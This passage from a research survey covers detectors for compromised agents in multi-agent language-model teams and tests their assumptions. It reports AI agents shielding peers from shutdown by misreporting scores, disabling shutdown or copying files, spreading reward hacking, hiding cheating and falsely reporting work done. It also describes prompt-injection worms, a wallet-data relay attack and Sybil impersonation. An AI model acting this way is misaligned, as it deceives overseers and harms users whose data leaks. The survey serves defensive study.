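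1. After each round of discussion, convert each agent's text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. Place the vectors on the team's communication graph.
3. Combine each agent's vector with those of its neighbours and calculate a score for how abnormal the agent looks.
4. Cut the links of the most abnormal agents before the next round.

Researchers judge these detectors mainly by two measures. The attack success rate measures damage. It is the share of agents that give wrong or harmful output, usually after three rounds, so it also counts mistakes the attack didn't cause. AUC measures identification by how often the detector gives a compromised agent a higher score than an honest one.

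### Learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built the detector that most later papers use for comparison. They staged conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and told some of the agents to attack the others, so they knew which ones were compromised. They used three kinds of attack:

- In prompt injection, the attacker's instructions tell it to argue for a wrong answer to a quiz question or to reject correct answers to a mathematics problem.
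- In a tool attack, the attacker takes a harmful instruction from the output of a tool and passes it on.
- In a memory attack, the attacker's context contains false information, and it tries to convince the others.

G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network on these conversations. In each layer, the network updates each agent's vector using the messages sent to that agent and the vectors of the agents that sent them. After the last layer, the network converts each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so they can still receive messages but can't send any.

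Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on five models in chains, trees, stars and random networks. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions from the CSQA dataset, 25 percent of answers were wrong before any discussion. Three rounds of prompt injection raised this to 74 percent without a defence and to 29 percent with G-Safeguard, so the detector prevented nearly all of the increase.

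The detector also worked on larger teams than it had trained on. After training on teams of eight, it cut the attack success rate in a team of 65 from 51 to 12 percent. In role-playing teams with varied roles, it identified attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy.

G-Safeguard did worse when the model and the attack both differed from those in its best results. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example, their success rate rose from 17 to 25 percent. Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

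### Learning only from normal conversations

Labelled attacks are hard to collect outside a laboratory, and a detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations alone. It works as follows:

1. Describe each agent by three vectors: its own, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole team's. A small neural network combines them into one.
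2. During training, choose some honest agents at random and add noise to their vectors, as a stand-in for an attack.
3. Train the network to give the untouched agents similar vectors and to keep the altered ones apart from them.
4. In use, score each agent by how little its vector resembles the others, and cut off the three agents with the highest scores.

With N agents, the score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ),

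where zᵢ is the agent's combined vector, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and the sum runs over all agents j, including i itself.

Suppose that the honest agents in the ring of five have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to a compromised agent, C. Each honest agent then scores −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.2)/5 = −0.78, and C scores −(1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = −0.36, so the detector ranks C as the most abnormal. If C, D and E are all compromised and write as much like one another as the honest agents do, they score −0.64 each, while A and B score −0.50. The detector would then rank the two honest agents as the most abnormal. Like the mutual-vouching method, this score depends on honest agents being in the majority. It also depends on the honest agents writing alike.

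Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on GPT-4o-mini agents in the same four topologies, with six combinations of attack and dataset. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, had AUCs that ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

Every test had exactly three compromised agents. Nearly all the published AUCs are consistent with teams of eight agents and an AUC calculated from the detector's final choice of three. If so, an AUC of 0.80 means that the detector caught an average of 2.25 compromised agents per question and wrongly flagged 0.75 honest ones. Choosing three agents at random would catch about 1.1 compromised agents.

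G-Safeguard fell behind BlindGuard when tested on a type of attack it had not been trained on. After training on prompt injection, it reached an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.64 against memory attacks on the same dataset, which corresponds to about 1.5 or 1.6 attackers out of three. BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.79. A high score on familiar attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will handle unfamiliar ones.

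BlindGuard also benefits from knowing how many agents are compromised. In one variant, it cut off every agent whose score passed a fixed threshold. Memory attacks then succeeded 15 percent of the time in the random network, compared with 9 percent when it always cut off three agents. The success rate rose by a similar amount in the star network and changed little in the chain and the tree. If no agent is compromised, a detector that must flag three will flag three honest ones. The team may still answer correctly, since accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points in BlindGuard's attack-free tests.

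### Attackers that try to blend in

In most of these tests, the attackers try to persuade the other agents but don't try to evade the detector. In one of two tests with less obvious attackers, Miao and colleagues showed the attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed about the same, between 0.76 and 0.84.

In the second, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its accomplices. In the star network, 17 percent of agents ended up wrong with BlindGuard and 20 percent with G-Safeguard. But the decoy weakened the attack. Without a defence, the decoy attack succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the ordinary attack.

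BlindGuard's errors show what a better attacker might do. On a question about how likely a pupil was to have to hand in homework, the detector missed attackers who stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework. It also blamed honest agents who laid out their calculation in an unusual way.

In another case, the detector wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star network. Cutting that agent's links still stopped the attack, because every message between the other agents had to pass through it. A low attack success rate therefore does not prove that the detector found the compromised agent.

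### Scoring individual words

An attacker may hide one harmful instruction in a long, otherwise normal message, and a single vector for the whole message can obscure it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard, which uses a vector for each token as well as one for the whole message. XG-Guard averages the agents' vectors to find the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each message and each token departs from it.

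Suspicious words can pull the token-level theme towards the attacker, which makes the honest agents look abnormal. To correct for this, XG-Guard weights the token scores by their covariance with the message scores. If the two sets of scores mark different agents as abnormal, the covariance is negative and reverses the token scores. A plain average of the two did much worse. In tool attacks on tree-shaped teams, AUC fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

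XG-Guard, trained without labelled attacks, had an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00 on the same kinds of attack used to test BlindGuard. BlindGuard scored between 0.56 and 0.94 in the same tests, which again used GPT-4o-mini, four topologies and a fixed choice of three suspects.

Better identification did not always reduce the damage. For prompt injection on CSQA in the random network, XG-Guard had an AUC of 0.91 and BlindGuard 0.75, yet the attack succeeded 25 percent of the time with either. Many of the remaining wrong answers may be ordinary errors that the attack did not cause, and detecting attackers cannot prevent those.

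XG-Guard can also show an investigator which words raised an agent's score. In Pan and colleagues' examples, these included "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", and sometimes punctuation marks. The highlighted words are a useful place to start reading, but they show only why XG-Guard rated the message as unusual. An honest agent that quotes an attacker to warn the others would use the same words.

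### Separating attackers from the agents they mislead

Suppose C persuades D that a wrong total is right, and D repeats it to E. D is following its instructions but spreading the error. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent like D infected if the attacker never controlled it directly and it gave an acceptable answer before the discussion but a wrong or harmful one later.

INFA-Guard estimates two probabilities for each agent, one that it is an original attacker and one that it has been infected. It tracks how each agent's text changes between rounds, because an infected agent's position shifts while an attacker's is wrong from the start. It also assumes that an infection must come from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard either clears it or changes its verdict on one of the neighbours. It then replaces attackers with copies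 of an honest agent and uses a language model to clean up infected agents' replies. This preserves the network's structure, which cutting links would change.

In random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents, tool attacks succeeded 67.5 percent of the time without a defence, 13.1 percent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 percent with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the figures were 38.3, 18.0 and 6.1 percent. With the larger Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of prompt injection on CSQA from 79.3 to 13.4 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for G-Safeguard. These figures combine the effects of detection and repair, so they don't measure how often INFA-Guard told attackers and infected agents apart.

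### Tracing an error back to its source

PropGuard (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to recover the whole path along which an attack spread. Its graph has a separate node for each agent's state in each round. A link joins an agent's state in one round to its state in the next, and to the next state of any agent that used its message.

PropGuard first uses a small neural network to give every node a risk score based only on the agent's reply. An inspector, a language model that can see only the nearby part of the graph, starts from the riskiest nodes. It reads the messages, memory contents and tool results there, then either adds one neighbouring node to the suspicious region or stops. Each addition reveals more of the graph. Another language model then judges which nodes in the region are harmful. PropGuard treats a harmful node with no harmful node before it as a source, repairs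 it, and reruns the later steps that depended on it.

Yan and colleagues trained the inspector with reinforcement learning on random networks, then tested it unchanged on chains, trees and stars of GPT-4o-mini agents. Across five attack settings, attacks succeeded 23 to 56 percent of the time without a defence, 11 to 27 percent with G-Safeguard, and 5 to 21 percent with PropGuard.

PropGuard limits the inspector's view of the network to keep the search small. The defender still has the complete graph, and PropGuard scores every node on it before the inspector begins, so the method is not a solution for partly known networks.

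Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, trace influence in the other direction, starting from the team's final answer. A language model outside the team gives each message a mark g. The mark is 1 if the receiver's next answer builds on the message, −1 if it contradicts the message, and 0 if the message had little effect. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if it agrees with the team's final answer and −1 if it does not. Scores for earlier rounds then follow from

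Score(i) = (1/kᵢ) × Σ gᵢⱼ × Score(j),

where kᵢ is the number of agents to which i sent messages and j stands for each receiver in the next round. The method averages each agent's scores over all rounds. It suspects an agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5, on average.

Suppose five agents all exchange messages for two rounds, and only C has the wrong total. If the others reject it, C scores −1 in both rounds and everyone else scores 1, so C differs from the others by 2 and comes under suspicion. If the others instead adopt C's total in the second round, C scores 1 in both rounds. The others score −1 in the first round, because they all abandoned their answers, and 1 in the second. Their average is 0, so C differs from them by only 1 and escapes suspicion. Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker to stand out by its unusually high score, but in this small example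 the difference isn't large enough.

The experiments used teams of GPT-4o agents, with either five equal agents or five agents and two reviewers, to answer exam questions. Across five kinds of attack, the method detected the attacker 92 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 to 88 percent for G-Safeguard. When the links and the choice of attacker changed during the test, the method stayed at 92 to 94 percent, while G-Safeguard fell to 83 to 84 percent. The gap was widest for attackers that copied another agent's text and slightly changed its meaning. When teams with reviewers changed in this way, the method caught 94 percent of these attackers and G-Safeguard caught 74 percent.

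The links changed, but nobody concealed the changes. The monitoring program had every message, along with its sender and receiver.

### Comparing scores from different papers

The test that these papers most often share is prompt injection on CSQA in a random network of GPT-4o-mini agents. Their attack success rates after three rounds were:

| Tested by | No defence | G-Safeguard | The paper's own new detector |
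|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54% | 29% | – |
| Miao and colleagues | 42% | 19% | 30% (BlindGuard) |
| Pan and colleagues | 38% | 19% | 25% (XG-Guard) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 59% | 32% | 23% (INFA-Guard) |
| Yan and colleagues | 45% | 27% | 18% (PropGuard) |

The rate without a defence varies by 21 percentage points, even though the dataset, model, topology and type of attack are nominally the same. The detectors' rankings also change. Zhou and colleagues found that INFA-Guard beat G-Safeguard by about eight points, whereas Yan and colleagues found it slightly worse, at 29 percent against 27. A difference of a few points between two detectors therefore means little unless the same team tested both, and even then an independent test would be more convincing.

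### Subtle attacks and agents that work at their own pace

Most graph-based detectors are designed for agents that send messages in rounds. In many real teams, an agent instead starts when its task is ready, so some act several times while others wait. A detector that needs one new message from each agent in every round then receives a mix of old and new ones.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compared graph-based detectors with their own system, AcMAS, under both conditions. They also tested subtle attacks, in which the text looks harmless although the attack has disrupted the agent's reasoning. They report F1 scores:

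| Attacks | Timing | Graph-based detectors | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | In rounds | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Subtle | No rounds | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| All types | In rounds | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| All types | No rounds | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The paper's abstract presents the last two rows as results for subtle attacks. Irregular timing hurt the graph-based detectors far more than subtlety did. An F1 score of 0.38 is very low, since a program that flagged every agent would score 0.40 if a quarter of them were compromised.

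AcMAS uses neither the graph nor the text. It records a model's activations, the numbers that the model calculates internally while it writes. For each reply, it takes the activations of the final layer at the last token as a vector h. In advance, it scales such vectors from normal conversations to the same length and averages them to get a reference vector μ. An agent comes under suspicion if

δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩

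exceeds a threshold, where the angle brackets stand for the similarity between the two vectors. AcMAS then pushes the agent's activations back towards the reference and lets it continue working. According to Xu and colleagues, teams completed 97 percent of their tasks this way, compared with 83 percent when the defence isolated suspects. F1 stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 across several open models, teams of 8 to 80 agents, and attack rates of up to 40 percent of agents.

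This makes AcMAS the best fit for a team whose links are unknown, provided that the defender can read every agent's activations. A company can do this if it runs all its agents on open models, but normally not if it buys access to a closed model. When agents belong to different owners, each owner would have to supply its own agents' activations and could falsify them. AcMAS also needs a separate reference vector for each type of model, and examples of both normal and compromised behaviour to set the threshold.

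### What happens when links are hidden or wrong?

In their main experiments, G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard all received the true communication graph, with no missing or false links. In practice, the graph may be wrong, especially if the defender had to infer it from messages.

The detectors' designs suggest some likely effects of an incomplete map. Suppose that C misleads E through a shared spreadsheet that is not on the map. INFA-Guard's design assumes that the infection came from one of E's listed neighbours, A or D, so it may clear E or wrongly flag A or D. PropGuard would find no harmful node before E and could treat E as the source. Even if a detector correctly identified C and cut its listed links, C could still mislead E through the spreadsheet.

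One of BlindGuard's tests suggests that a detector can still work without the graph. Miao and colleagues compared agents' original text vectors directly, with no graph and no training. For prompt injection on CSQA, this simple method had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the full system. In the random network, it did slightly better than the full system. Much of BlindGuard's performance apparently comes from detecting that attackers write something different from everyone else. An incorrect graph could still be worse than no graph, because it would mix the wrong agents' messages into each score. Researchers could easily measure this by deleting or inventing a tenth of the links before giving the graph to a detector.

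### Why finding an honest mistake is a different task

On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark for failure attribution, the best early methods identified the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven. Those scores are far below the detection rates of 90 percent or more in several experiments above.

The gap does not show that honest mistakes are generally harder to find than attackers, because the attackers in these experiments follow a few standard instructions and argue for the same wrong answer round after round, which gives a detector several chances to notice them. A decisive mistake may occur only once in a long log, and each one can be different. C's wrong addition looks much like a correct one, so a detector that compares writing styles would probably miss it, and someone would have to check the sum to find it.

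An honest agent also leaves useful evidence. If C added the wrong column, its log will usually show which column it used, and an investigator can correct that step and rerun the rest to see whether the team succeeds. An agent that is hiding can give a convincing reason for the wrong figure or behave properly during the rerun. It can also cause another agent to make the visible mistake. For example, a compromised C could tell D that all the figures are in thousands, so that D writes a total a thousand times too large. Correcting either agent's step would fix the summary, so an investigator who thinks C's remark was innocent would blame D.

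A method that scores well on Who&When may therefore still miss an agent that hides, and the detectors' scores do not show whether the detectors can explain why a team failed.

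## Do teams of language-model agents meet the assumptions of these methods?

Detectors have been scored in tests, but their performance is not guaranteed. The theorems guarantee results only when agents behave as assumed. Most of the theorems assume that honest agents judge their peers correctly, that few agents are compromised, and that the same agents stay compromised until the search ends. All of them assume that right and wrong behaviour can be clearly distinguished. Experiments on language models, most of them from 2026, now provide evidence on each of these assumptions.

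### Reviewing a peer's work

The PMC model assumes that an honest agent's test always gives the right answer. Language models come close to meeting this assumption on some narrow tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test. In one experiment, a reviewer agent read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that often cheated in the same study, so the model was much better at recognising cheating than at refraining from it.

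Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that their verifier agents stopped most cheats. But most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automated test, and even the verifiers that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions.

A reviewer's errors also depend on whose work it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated models that were more accurate. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as right when it chose the same one, and marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. In a team, reviewers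 could therefore falsely accuse the most capable agent.

Researchers disagree about whether models also favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rated their own texts above others that human readers considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early tests did not separate bias from quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

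### Shielding a peer from shutdown

A reviewer may also know the right verdict and report a different one. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tests whether models protect one another. In one task, a critic agent scores 20 outputs from another agent, whose work is bad enough to fail. A failing score means the other agent will be shut down. The critic also finds a record of how well the two have worked together, but nobody asks it to protect its peer.

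All eight models shielded peers in some way, such as by misreporting results, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's files to another server. Rates of these behaviours reached 99 percent and were higher when the peer had been cooperative. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some critics graded accurately when they thought people were watching but altered the scores otherwise.

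A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found the same trend in most scenarios, though one model's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the models protected the employee about as much, so loyalty to other AI systems is unlikely to explain the behavior. The motive matters less for identifying a compromised agent than the fact that the models gave false reports.

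One such report can defeat the mutual-vouching method of Alon and colleagues. In the network of ten agents where 2, 6 and 10 are compromised, suppose that agent 3, which is otherwise honest, falsely vouches for agent 2, and 2 vouches for 3 in return. Agent 2 then joins the majority group, so the reader accepts it as honest. The reader also wrongly marks agent 1 as compromised, because 1 is outside the group and next to 2. The reader could notice that agent 7, which is in the same group, accuses 2, but the method's five steps don't include that check.

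The plan in which five agents each test the next two has the same weakness. If C is compromised and both its testers, A and B, shield it, C can vouch for the agents it tests, and every report will be favourable. If only B shields C, no set of at most two compromised agents is consistent with the reports. Someone reading them can then tell that an assumption has failed, but not which agent is compromised.

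Alweiss's method of repeating each question corrects random mistakes, but not false reports that shield a peer. An owner could hide the peer's identity and the consequences of a bad review from the reviewer. This may reduce shielding, since reviewers shielded a peer more when it had a stronger record of cooperation. Where outputs are checkable, a fixed program can run the test instead. The program doesn't shield peers, so the assumption holds again for whatever it can check.

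### False accusations

The theorems also assume that honest agents don't invent evidence. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and voted on one another's posts. An attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to support the claim.

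The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the claim. Other agents invented supporting details, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent that called the discussion a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the thread led back to the attacker.

This was one staged accusation, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the protocols of Tomala and of Laclau and colleagues cannot handle such a case, because they tolerate at most one misbehaving agent at a time. When dozens of agents invent observations, extra routes through the network only deliver more false reports.

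A platform could require accusers to provide evidence they could not have written themselves, such as a message signed by the accused agent. Agents could still gossip, but the platform would no longer judge an agent by the number of its accusers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Giving several agents the same task avoids the need for them to judge each other. However, this method assumes that honest agents agree because they are right, and language models also agree on wrong answers.

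Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different providers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about one question in seven the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. On those questions, a method that treats disagreement with the majority as evidence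 of compromise would have flagged a model that was right.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because any model is more likely to choose a tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Its score has a maximum of 1 and is 0 if two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, given their error rates and how tempting each option is.

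They then looked for features that predict shared errors. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference, but shared patterns in their writing did. These were measured by how much space a compression program could save by storing the two models' texts together. The pairs with the most shared patterns scored 0.167 on average, and those with the fewest scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore halve the excess of shared errors, but it doesn't make the models independent.

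Pelc and Upfal's randomly chosen panel relies on its members failing independently. If they all run on one model and the same malicious document compromises them all, the panel is no more reliable than a single agent.

Shared weaknesses make a fault bound hard to justify, though they don't invalidate the theorems that use one, because those theorems don't assume that faults are independent. The five-agent plan works whenever at most two agents are compromised, but one web page that all five read could compromise the whole team.

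Using different models in a team is still worthwhile, especially if an attack works on only some of them. It helps less with mistakes that most models share. For those, a source outside the team, such as a calculation or a trusted database, is more useful than another agent's vote.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Even if few agents are compromised at first, the others may copy them. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the code had passed the automated check.

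Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 33 percent cheated in the first round when working in teams, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

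In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. The reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats left the rejected code in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it then cheated. This is awkward for the PMC model because the test results were almost always correct, yet the number of compromised agents still grew.

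Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Most agents in these networks were still honest, as the mutual-vouching theorem of Alon and colleagues requires. But its guarantee for Ramanujan graphs needs at least 100 neighbours per agent, and these agents had six. Maurer and Tixeuil's method requires compromised agents to be far apart, but copying produces clusters of compromised neighbours. In the labelled teams, a majority of agents often cheated, so no method that depends on an honest majority would have worked.

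The folk-theorem protocols also rely on reports from the neighbours who see a misdeed, and those neighbours may copy it. In the ring, only B and D see what C does. If each independently had a 44 percent chance of copying C, both would remain honest only 31 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for whether a cheat spreads. Each new agent sees k earlier programs that passed the test. Write θ₁ for the chance that it successfully cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u₀ for its chance of passing when it sees none. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by

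R = kθ₁/u₀.

With k = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.4, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. If the agents are better programmers and u₀ is 0.8, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out because genuine solutions displace the cheats. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without an example to copy, but many of Vaid's agents cheated without one.

### How general is the copying?

The results vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A team of such agents would come much closer to meeting the assumption than a team of gpt-5.6-luna agents.

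Hu and colleagues found a different ranking with other models and other cheats. After seeing ten programs by a small model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could try again, it cheated in about 25 percent of cases. An owner therefore can't use a model's good behaviour in one test to bound the number of compromised agents in another setting. Mixing models doesn't by itself stop cheating from spreading either, since the cheat passed from a small open model to much stronger ones.

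In Vaid's second round of problems in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the habit of cheating did not persist there. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again within the same conversation (70 percent versus 32 percent). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a message board they had built. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking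 for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse to cheat more than a reason to. The foundation also knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, and every method based on peer reports needs some agents to report what they see.

Early warnings can reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, with one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. This would remove the false approval, but the experiments with rejected cheats suggest that some agents would still copy what they read.

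### Attacks that recruit new agents

The PMC model assumes that no agent switches between honest and compromised while the tests run. An attacker can break this assumption with a prompt injection that tells each agent to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (2024) demonstrated such attacks in teams of language models. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the number of infected agents in these demonstrations grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off as few uninfected agents remained. The attack spread faster when all agents shared one message history.

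Microsoft Research sent one agent a message that described a relay game. The agent was to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. (A later post by Microsoft Research mentions more than 100 agents, but the original account gives six for this test.)

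Some models are much harder to recruit than others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to create instructions that would make agents adopt an idea and spread it. In teams of six coding agents, a call for AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and few ideas reached the team when the first agent could contact it only through an intermediary. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

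In another experiment, agents met in pairs and then had their working context erased. The ideas survived because infected agents had written them into their memory files, so restarting an agent is not enough to repair it. Some ideas also changed as agents retold them. One began as a statement about AI rights and became a promise to treat the next agent as real, and it kept spreading. An investigator who searched for the original wording would miss the later carriers.

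Once Wildon's search strategy finds an honest agent, it uses that agent to judge all the others. If that agent becomes compromised during testing, every later answer is unreliable, and whoever reads the results has no reason to notice. Finding and repairing one agent per round also fails if the remaining compromised agents recruit more than one new member per round, because the number of compromised agents then keeps growing.

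Testing a peer can infect the tester, because the tester has to read what the peer wrote. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that reading can be more dangerous than writing in language-model systems.

An owner who controls the whole team can largely restore this assumption by stopping all messages, saving each agent's context and memory files, and running the tests on copies. Each tester should start fresh for each test, so that what it reads from one agent can't affect its verdict on the next. The result then describes the team as it was when it was copied. When the agents belong to different owners, no single person can stop them all.

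The protocols of Laclau and colleagues are less sensitive to change because the deviator can differ from one period to the next. But they allow only one deviator at a time, and a spreading attack soon exceeds that limit.

### Agents that help an attacker without knowing it

In another of Microsoft's tests, an attacker asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire. The second agent received nothing that mentioned the attacker, and over five messages it disclosed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation.

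The theory has no good category for the go-between. If it counts as compromised, its neighbours can identify it correctly, but the attacker can still recruit another. If it counts as honest, agents that truthfully report what it did will be accusing an honest agent. Tomala's theorem guarantees that the group can learn which player took a faulty action, which here would be the go-between, but not that it can learn who requested the action.

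A signed log is more useful than a vote in this case, because an investigator could follow it back to the attacker's request. Microsoft Research recommends keeping clear records of what each agent said and to whom, because no single agent can see the whole chain.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's attempts to be careful. In a third test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as agents who could confirm it. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds and then handed over details of its private conversations. Many agents complied, though one refused because several agents making the same claim did not prove their authority.

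This is a Sybil attack, and it defeats any rule that accepts a claim after t + 1 agents have repeated it. More testing among the agents won't fix it, so the platform has to control who can register, as Aiyer and colleagues assumed, or at least show which accounts belong to the same owner.

### When nobody can define the correct action

Researchers needed several checks to identify cheating even in programming, where right and wrong seem easy to tell apart. Vaid's first automatic detector was right about 78 percent of the submissions it flagged as cheating. After a revision, it was right about at least 99 percent of them in the next six experiments. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one. They did not count programs that listed the expected answers, which some of their models also wrote.

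Open-ended work is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues compared 20 models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions with human ratings, but noted that such judgements are subjective. A disagreement may mean that the model is wrong or that the human rater missed something. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, coding agents dropped their task to plan a system for translating whale calls, but each message on its own looked like a harmless exchange of ideas.

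Agents may also misdescribe what they did. During Microsoft's fictional audit, one agent reported that it had completed the verification process, but the system logs showed that it had not. Hu and colleagues found that two of their four trained models almost always hid or disguised their cheating in the reasoning they wrote alongside the code, and the other two did so about 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads only an agent's account of its work will miss much of this.

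The PMC model, residuals and blame functions all fail without an agreed correct action, because a test result can't be right or wrong if passing is undefined. Giving several agents the same task doesn't help much, because honest agents also give different answers.

An owner can still apply the theorems to the parts of a job that have a definite answer. In the sales team, C's total must equal the sum of the regional figures, the numbers in D's summary must match that total, and no agent may send email to an address outside an approved list. Ordinary programs can check these rules from the files and the mail server's records, without asking any agent what it did, but they can't judge whether D chose its words to make a bad quarter look good.

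## When should a suspected agent be cut off, and when is naming it unnecessary?

When nearly all agents are honest, even an accurate detector is wrong about most of the agents it accuses. Suppose one agent in 100 is compromised, and a detector flags 90 percent of compromised agents and 5 percent of honest ones. On average it flags 0.9 compromised agents and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged agent is compromised is

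0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%.

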